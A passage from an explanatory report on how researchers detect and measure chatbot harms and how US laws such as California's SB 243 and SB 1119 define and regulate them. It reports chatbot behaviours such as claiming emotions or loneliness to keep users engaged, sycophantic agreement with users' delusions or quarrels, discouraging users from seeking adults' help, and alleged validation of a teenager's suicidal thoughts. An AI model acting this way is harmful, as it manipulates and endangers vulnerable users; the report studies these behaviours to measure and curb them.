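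Precision depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a detector with the same recall wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent replies. If a tenth of all replies contain the behaviour, 99% of its flags are correct. If only one in 1,000 does, the share of correct flags falls to 43%, because innocent replies vastly outnumber the others. The Microsoft test used replies to messages designed to provoke the behaviours, so its figure of 0.86 may not hold for ordinary conversations.

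Akpinar and colleagues also tried the detector on real conversations. In a small public set of examples from the study of delusional spirals, a person confirmed 96.6% of its flags. For Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit, the estimate was 76.3%. Role-play was a particular problem in the Replika conversations. The language model on its own flagged claims of a physical body in more than a quarter of the replies, mostly in stage directions such as one character taking another's hand. Whether these count as claims to have a body depends on how the category is defined, so a better detector wouldn't resolve the problem.

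In a sample of general conversations with older OpenAI models, the two-stage detector flagged 1.5% of replies. The paper gives a rate of 0.4% for the language model alone. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the detector is designed to flag a reply only if the language model also flags it.

### Why a detection is not a harm

A flag records only what a chatbot wrote, so it doesn't show whether the reader was the invented 15-year-old or the 40-year-old who found the same message silly. Akpinar and colleagues say that a single detection is not evidence of psychological harm and that nobody should use detections to judge individual users.

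The absence of flags does not show that a conversation is safe either. The detector looks for a promise of unconditional agreement, so it would not flag the chatbot that praised a woman all week as her quarrel with a colleague grew, unless the chatbot promised to keep praising her. The eight behaviours do not include ignoring a suicidal message. Akpinar and colleagues chose behaviours that can be detected in a single reply, and they intend the list as a starting point.

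They suggest looking for patterns instead of single flags. In 705 conversations from the delusion study, flags tended to follow one another. They measured this with a ratio:

lift = P(flag in the next reply, given a flag in this one) ÷ P(flag in any reply)

The lift ranged from about 3.6 for claiming emotions to 7.3 for attachment reinforcement. This supports counting flags over whole conversations, but it doesn't show that one flagged reply leads to another. If a tenth of conversations were romantic, and half the replies in those were flagged at random and none elsewhere, the overall rate would be 5%. The chance of a flag right after a flagged reply would be 50%, a lift of 10, even though no reply had influenced the next. To detect escalation, researchers would have to compare early and late replies within the same conversation.

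Nguyen and colleagues' detectors for reliance analyze the user's messages rather than the chatbot's, but both kinds of detector still depend on what someone typed.

### Asking what happened to the person

Morrin and colleagues argue that researchers must also track what happens to users. Besides the measures already mentioned for delusion, such as certainty, the wish to continue and sleep, they would ask how agitated people feel after a conversation and find out what they do later. If a man who suspects his neighbours becomes surer of it after 20 minutes with one chatbot and less sure after 20 minutes with another, researchers learn more about the two products from that difference than from the number of flattering replies in each.

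These measures don't require a coder to guess someone's state of mind, but they have other problems. A rise in certainty is harmless if the belief is true. People in a manic episode may misjudge how agitated they are. A change measured after 20 minutes may be gone by the next morning, which is one reason to also ask about sleep and later behaviour.

Morrin and colleagues propose a system run by clinicians for studying serious outcomes, because they want to move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". Clinicians would submit brief reports of episodes that they suspect a chatbot contributed to. Patients who consented would donate their conversations, and researchers would link these to health records of hospital admissions, changes in medication, self-harm and detention under mental health law.

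Reports of suspected cases don't show how many people were at risk. If clinicians report 40 admissions after heavy chatbot use, researchers can conclude little from that number without knowing how many heavy users there are and how many similar people are admitted without heavy use. The system would therefore also need to enrol and follow users who are well. Suppose 20 of 10,000 enrolled heavy users are admitted within a year, compared with 15 of 10,000 similar people who use chatbots less. The difference of 5 per 10,000 is a first estimate of the effect, though heavy users may differ in ways the researchers failed to match.

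Health records have gaps similar to those in news reports. They include hospital admissions but not lost friendships, and they contain little about people who can't afford care. Linking intimate conversations to medical files also creates risks, which Morrin and colleagues propose to reduce through anonymisation, secure research environments and strict limits on access.

The methods would record very different things about the invented 15-year-old whose companion tells him it is lonely:

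| Method | What it counts | What it would record about him |
|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Publicly reported events | Probably nothing |
| Social media analysis | Posts | His complaint, if he or a parent wrote one |
| Detectors | Replies containing a defined behaviour | Most of the companion's messages about its loneliness |
| Questions after a conversation | Changes in the people who take part | His wish to keep talking, and how he slept |
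| Linked health records | Treatment and diagnosed conditions | Nothing, unless he saw a doctor |

Showing whether the messages made him lose sleep would require combining detection with a separate measure of outcomes. Akpinar and colleagues call linking their detections to such measures the most important next step, and Morrin and colleagues suggest supervised experiments that compare different chatbot settings. For example, researchers could give volunteers one of two versions of a companion chatbot, use the detector to confirm that only one version asks people to stay, and then ask all the volunteers how they sleep.

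Such an experiment might have to be large. If the messages raised the share of people who sleep badly from 20% to 22%, researchers would need about 6,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the effect fell mainly on isolated users, and raised the share of them who sleep badly from 20% to 30%, about 300 isolated people in each group would be enough. Researchers would have to record users' circumstances from the start to know whom to recruit.

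## Where do laws and policy proposals draw the lines?

Categories that are too narrow cause researchers to miss cases, and in law they may leave a company with no duty towards someone its product has hurt. US states considered about 100 chatbot bills in the first seven months of 2026 and enacted 16, according to JCOTS. Several states modelled their bills on California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025.

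In September 2026 Newsom signed a second chatbot law, SB 1119, also called "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

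### Companion products and general-purpose chatbots

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can sustain a relationship over several conversations and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Because this definition depends on what a system can do rather than what the company sells it for, the law firm ZwillGen (2025) concluded that it covers many general-purpose models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an official analysis of SB 1119, also treats ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots. The law would therefore protect a widower who signed up to ChatGPT for help with his taxes and now tells it about his day every evening.

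California's SB 243 excludes some customer-service bots, video-game characters and smart speakers. A character in a fishing game could tell a child every night that the village will be sad until she comes back. If the character can talk only about the game, SB 243 doesn't apply, even though a companion app could send almost the same message. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support for the bill after industry representatives obtained changes such as the exemptions for games and speakers.

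SB 1119 keeps this definition of a companion chatbot. Two Virginia bills from 2026 tried others:

| Bill | What it covers, in JCOTS's summary | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| HB 635 | AI that "simulates a sustained human-like relationship" by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions and keeping up personal dialogue | A general-purpose chatbot that a depressed man confides in, if it never asks him anything unprompted |
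| SB 796 | Almost any chatbot that holds open-ended conversations, if its operator has at least 500,000 monthly users | A new companion app with 400,000 users |

Virginia's legislature sent both bills to JCOTS for study. JCOTS concluded that lawmakers shouldn't separate AI companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship. In a survey it cites, 59% of US teenagers had used ChatGPT and 9% had used Character.AI. The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support chose a product marketed for companionship.

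Companion products did much worse than general-purpose ones in the test of simulated adolescent crises, which is a reason to scrutinize them more closely. A law that restricts risky features would lead to that closer scrutiny without a separate category for companion products, because they tend to have more of those features.

JCOTS would still exempt chatbots that are shown to be low-risk or that have built-in limits, such as a cap of three hours of continuous use. This cap alone would be a poor reason for an exemption, since the invented 15-year-old could talk to such a companion for two hours every night.

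### Minors and adults

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as the first of the early companion laws to include protections tailored to minors. The law gives users two levels of protection:

| User | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Say that the chatbot isn't human, if a reasonable person would be misled; maintain a protocol for suicide and self-harm |
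| Someone the company "knows is a minor" | Also say that the chatbot is AI; suggest a break at least every three hours; take reasonable measures against sexual images and against telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct |

A 14-year-old who gives his real age and talks to a companion chatbot all Saturday would get the reminders, but he would not if he stopped after two hours. A 15-year-old who claims to be 21 would not get them either, unless the company knew the user was a minor.

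SB 1119 closes much of this gap. Companies must determine each user's age, starting with information from the device's operating system or an app store, or else treat every user as a child. Children's default settings turn off push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, and only if the child's account is linked to the parent's.

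These limits would interrupt the hypothetical boy's long evenings with his companion, though he could move to another company's product after two hours. They could also interrupt a 17-year-old revising for an exam, because the definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough to include ChatGPT.

The law treats a 7-year-old and a 15-year-old almost identically. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July would have required companies to assess how risks differ by age group and stage of development. The final text drops this requirement, although its rules on memory differ somewhat for users aged 16 and 17.

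The change from SB 243 to SB 1119 may also leave a gap. SB 1119 repeals SB 243's rules for minors, which still apply in December 2026. It sets no separate date for the repeal, and most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to GovBuddy. SB 1119's main new duties begin six months after that. Read literally, the two laws require neither break reminders for minors nor specific measures against sexual content in the first half of 2027.

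Lawmakers have political as well as developmental reasons to draw the line at 18. A White House executive order discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors for this reason.

In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, Oduro (2026) argues that protections should cover adults as well as minors. Researchers at Data & Society, the research institute where Oduro works, talked to chatbot users, clinicians and developers for over a year and found that chatbots could mimic intimacy, escalate distress or reinforce a user's detachment from reality at any age. Oduro wants states to restrict designs that encourage dependence for all users, and to require chatbots to become less engaging as a conversation goes on.

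Interviews can show that adults have these problems, but not how common the problems are or whether children suffer more. Still, every participant in Chandra and colleagues' survey of bad experiences was an adult, so adults may need some protection even if children need stronger protection.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, is more worried about laws that go too far. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, Ambrose accepts that child suicides and other tragedies show a need for regulation. But Ambrose argues that many bills copy ineffective measures from social media, such as age checks for every user and blanket bans, which cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose also opposes time limits set by law, and prefers parental controls, specific rules for conversations in which a child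 mentions suicide, and a "child flag" that parents can switch on when they set up a device.

Some bills propose a ban, such as the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from AI companions altogether. It had been introduced in Congress but not passed by August 2026. SB 1119 lets children use chatbots and relies first on age information from the device, much as the child flag would, so it is closer to ITIF's position than the GUARD Act is.

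The two approaches differ most when parents never open the settings. Under ITIF's proposal, the child has no flag and no time limit, while under SB 1119 the child has the strictest settings. Those settings help a child in trouble but are inconvenient for one doing homework.

Adults have a stronger claim to decide for themselves, and many would object to a law that stopped a 40-year-old from having a romantic role-play. As a compromise, JCOTS suggests that companies turn such features off by default and let adults turn them on. This would protect people who drift into a romance they weren't looking for, but it would do less for a lonely man who turns the feature on in the first week.

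### Suicide, sexual content and design features

SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol "for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The law names an outcome, suicide, but regulates what the chatbot writes. If a user says he wants to die, the chatbot must refer him to a crisis service. The law has no comparable rule for a woman who never mentions suicide but whose chatbot praises her all week as her quarrel with her colleagues grows.

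From July 2027, companies must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. Like the figures in OpenAI's reply to the Youth AI Safety Institute, this count won't show how many people needed a referral and didn't get one.

Another approach is to ban minors' access to chatbots that are capable of harmful behaviour. California's legislature passed such a bill, AB 1064, in 2025, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of, among other things, encouraging a child to self-harm. Virginia's HB 635 contains a similar ban. Because language models are unpredictable, almost any chatbot could encourage self-harm in some conversation, so a strict reading of "capable" could keep children off nearly all of them.

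SB 1119 instead requires "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards children. Some concern dangerous content, such as encouraging disordered eating. Others resemble the mechanisms in research taxonomies, as a comparison with Akpinar and colleagues' eight behaviours shows:

| Behaviour that companies must try to prevent | Closest category in Akpinar and colleagues' list |
|---|---|
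| Claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human" | Claiming consciousness, emotions or human experience |
| Discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often | Attachment reinforcement, if the chatbot presents this as meeting its own needs |
| Discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern | Human-replacement encouragement, in part |
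| Simulating romantic interest in the child | None |
| Praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | None, though a promise of unconditional agreement is related |

The invented companion's messages about its loneliness would fall under the first row, and also under the second if they urged the boy to return. The law would not require proof that the messages had made him lose sleep. But it would probably not apply to a chatbot that ends every reply with an intriguing question, which could keep a child talking just as long without discouraging a break.

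It could also miss quiet agreement. If a 16-year-old says her friends are plotting against her and the chatbot calmly agrees, it hasn't praised her. The July version of the bill came closer to covering this. It defined sycophancy as validating what users want with the main purpose or effect of keeping them engaged, and targeted cases likely to impair their autonomy. Companies could have disputed every part of that test. "Excessive praise" is narrower but easier to recognise in a transcript.

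Ambrose advises lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", but some evidence supports treating it as a risk factor. Cheng and colleagues, whose research the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites, found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. They also found that talking to a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to repair a conflict and more certain they were right, though this finding covers only attitudes after a single conversation.

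Oduro and Ambrose agree that lawmakers rely too much on labels. The people Data & Society spoke to generally knew they weren't talking to a human, so a reminder would have been of little use to them. It might be more useful to a four-year-old who thinks the chatbot gets hungry. Oduro would replace such reminders with regular warnings about a chatbot's limitations and the signs of dependence, while Ambrose advises against relying on warning labels to educate users.

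Under the final text, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a linked parent or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis helpline. It must also try to tell a parent if it learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. Lecher writes that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the rule is weaker than that because a company may choose the helpline alone.

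In *Kids' AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, Weiner (2026) calls for rules on engaging designs as well as on their effects. Weiner sees safety by design as the right goal, but argues that privacy laws and large penalties for injuring children are needed now to change companies' business models. Penalties don't require lawmakers to predict every harmful feature, but someone usually has to be hurt before they apply.

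### Virginia's recommendations

JCOTS also looks beyond named outcomes. Its August 2026 report recommends that Virginia's legislature reintroduce a chatbot bill based on six principles, each with several options:

| Principle | Examples of options |
|---|---|
| Mitigate extreme harms for all users | Crisis protocols; a clear way to report harmful conversations; no posing as a licensed professional |
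| Target design features | Break reminders every two hours; an exit that is as easy as staying; default models with limited sycophancy and no romance |
| Require transparency and accountability | Risk assessments and incident reports for state agencies; civil penalties |
| Give users choice | Settings that start out restrictive and that users can loosen |
| Learn from the law | A review of the reported data after one year |
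| Involve the people affected | Ask young people about draft bills |

The incident reports would be more informative than California's count of referrals, because companies would also have to report inappropriate responses to people in crisis. By default, children would get the strictest privacy settings and no romantic or sexual features, and parents could adjust these to suit the child's stage of development. JCOTS doesn't recommend a method for checking age and would apply the protections to minors' accounts, so a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult could avoid them.

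The principle of targeting design rather than content is hard to follow consistently. A two-hour reminder is clearly a design feature, but another of JCOTS's options, a default model that doesn't use personal pronouns or simulate empathy, amounts to a rule about what the chatbot may write.

This could matter in court because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot's replies count as speech and whether users have a right to receive them. JCOTS thought it was too early to say whether anyone would challenge the state laws on these grounds. A rule about session length or exit buttons would presumably be easier to defend than one about particular sentences.

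### What a court needs

A chatbot law can impose penalties without proof that anyone was injured. Under SB 1119, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could therefore cost a company up to $500 million.

Users who sue must show that they were hurt, and California's laws use different tests of harm for different purposes:

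| Purpose | Test |
|---|---|
| Deciding which harms to children a company must assess (SB 1119) | Foreseeable physical or financial harm; severe and foreseeable psychological harm to "a reasonable child"; highly offensive invasions of privacy; illegal discrimination |
| Deciding whether a child can sue (SB 1119) | "Actual harm" from a breach of certain duties; a financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress" |
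| Deciding whether any user can sue (SB 243) | "Injury in fact" from a violation, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation |

The phrase "a reasonable child" leaves out much of what researchers have learned about context. Most children would quickly forget some chatbot remarks that could distress a child with obsessive-compulsive disorder for weeks. A company could argue that its assessment didn't need to cover this harm. Similarly, most research taxonomies would include months of mild loneliness, but it might not be serious enough for a child to sue.

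A research taxonomy can describe the invented 15-year-old's case by listing the companion's messages, his lost sleep and his recent change of school. To win compensation for an injury, his parents would generally also have to prove that the company had a duty to protect him, that it breached the duty or sold a defective product, and that this caused his injury.

An earlier version of SB 1119 would have imposed a general duty on companies to ensure that their chatbots posed no "unreasonable risk" of a covered harm to minors, according to a summary published by CalMatters (2026). The final law has no such duty. A child hurt in a way that lawmakers didn't foresee would have to show that the company breached one of the law's more specific duties, or sue under another law.

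Under one common test in US law, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have made it safer. This resembles Knox and colleagues' comparison with a more responsibly designed companion, and it raises the same difficulty of deciding which alternatives are realistic. The boy's parents could point to an otherwise identical companion that never says it is lonely as the alternative design.

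Causation is harder, because the court has to decide what happened to one person. In an earlier invented example, 30% of isolated users who received guilt-inducing messages slept badly, compared with 20% of those who didn't. If the messages never helped anyone sleep, the chance that they caused the bad sleep of a randomly chosen user who received them and slept badly is:

(30 − 20) ÷ 30 = 33%

Of the isolated users who slept badly after getting the messages, two-thirds would have slept badly anyway. US civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, so these figures alone wouldn't be enough for any of the users to win. The messages would have to more than double the rate of bad sleep before the chance that they caused a given user's bad sleep exceeded 50%. Yet if a company sent them to a million isolated users, 100,000 of them would sleep badly because of the messages.

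Evidence about the individual can change the answer. The late-night messages would look much more likely to be a cause if the boy had slept well until they began and recovered when his parents deleted the app, and less likely if his sleep got worse in the week he changed schools, before he had downloaded the companion. The complaint over Adam Raine's death relies on this kind of evidence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises its allegations that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts for months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. Even if a court accepted every allegation, it would still have to consider what would have happened without those messages.

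A plaintiff can win before researchers have settled how a product affects the population. JCOTS describes a California case in which Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design, although the research on social media and mental health remains unsettled. Likewise, one family's victory over a chatbot company wouldn't show how often the company's product hurts people.

States can avoid part of this difficulty by suing over what a company told the public. In *Florida v. OpenAI*, filed in June 2026, the state's attorney general accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of "unfair and deceptive trade practices" for promoting ChatGPT in a way that leads ordinary consumers to believe it has clinical expertise. The main question in such a case is whether the marketing was misleading, so Florida may not have to prove that ChatGPT made a particular person ill. JCOTS reported no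 ruling when it described the case in August 2026.
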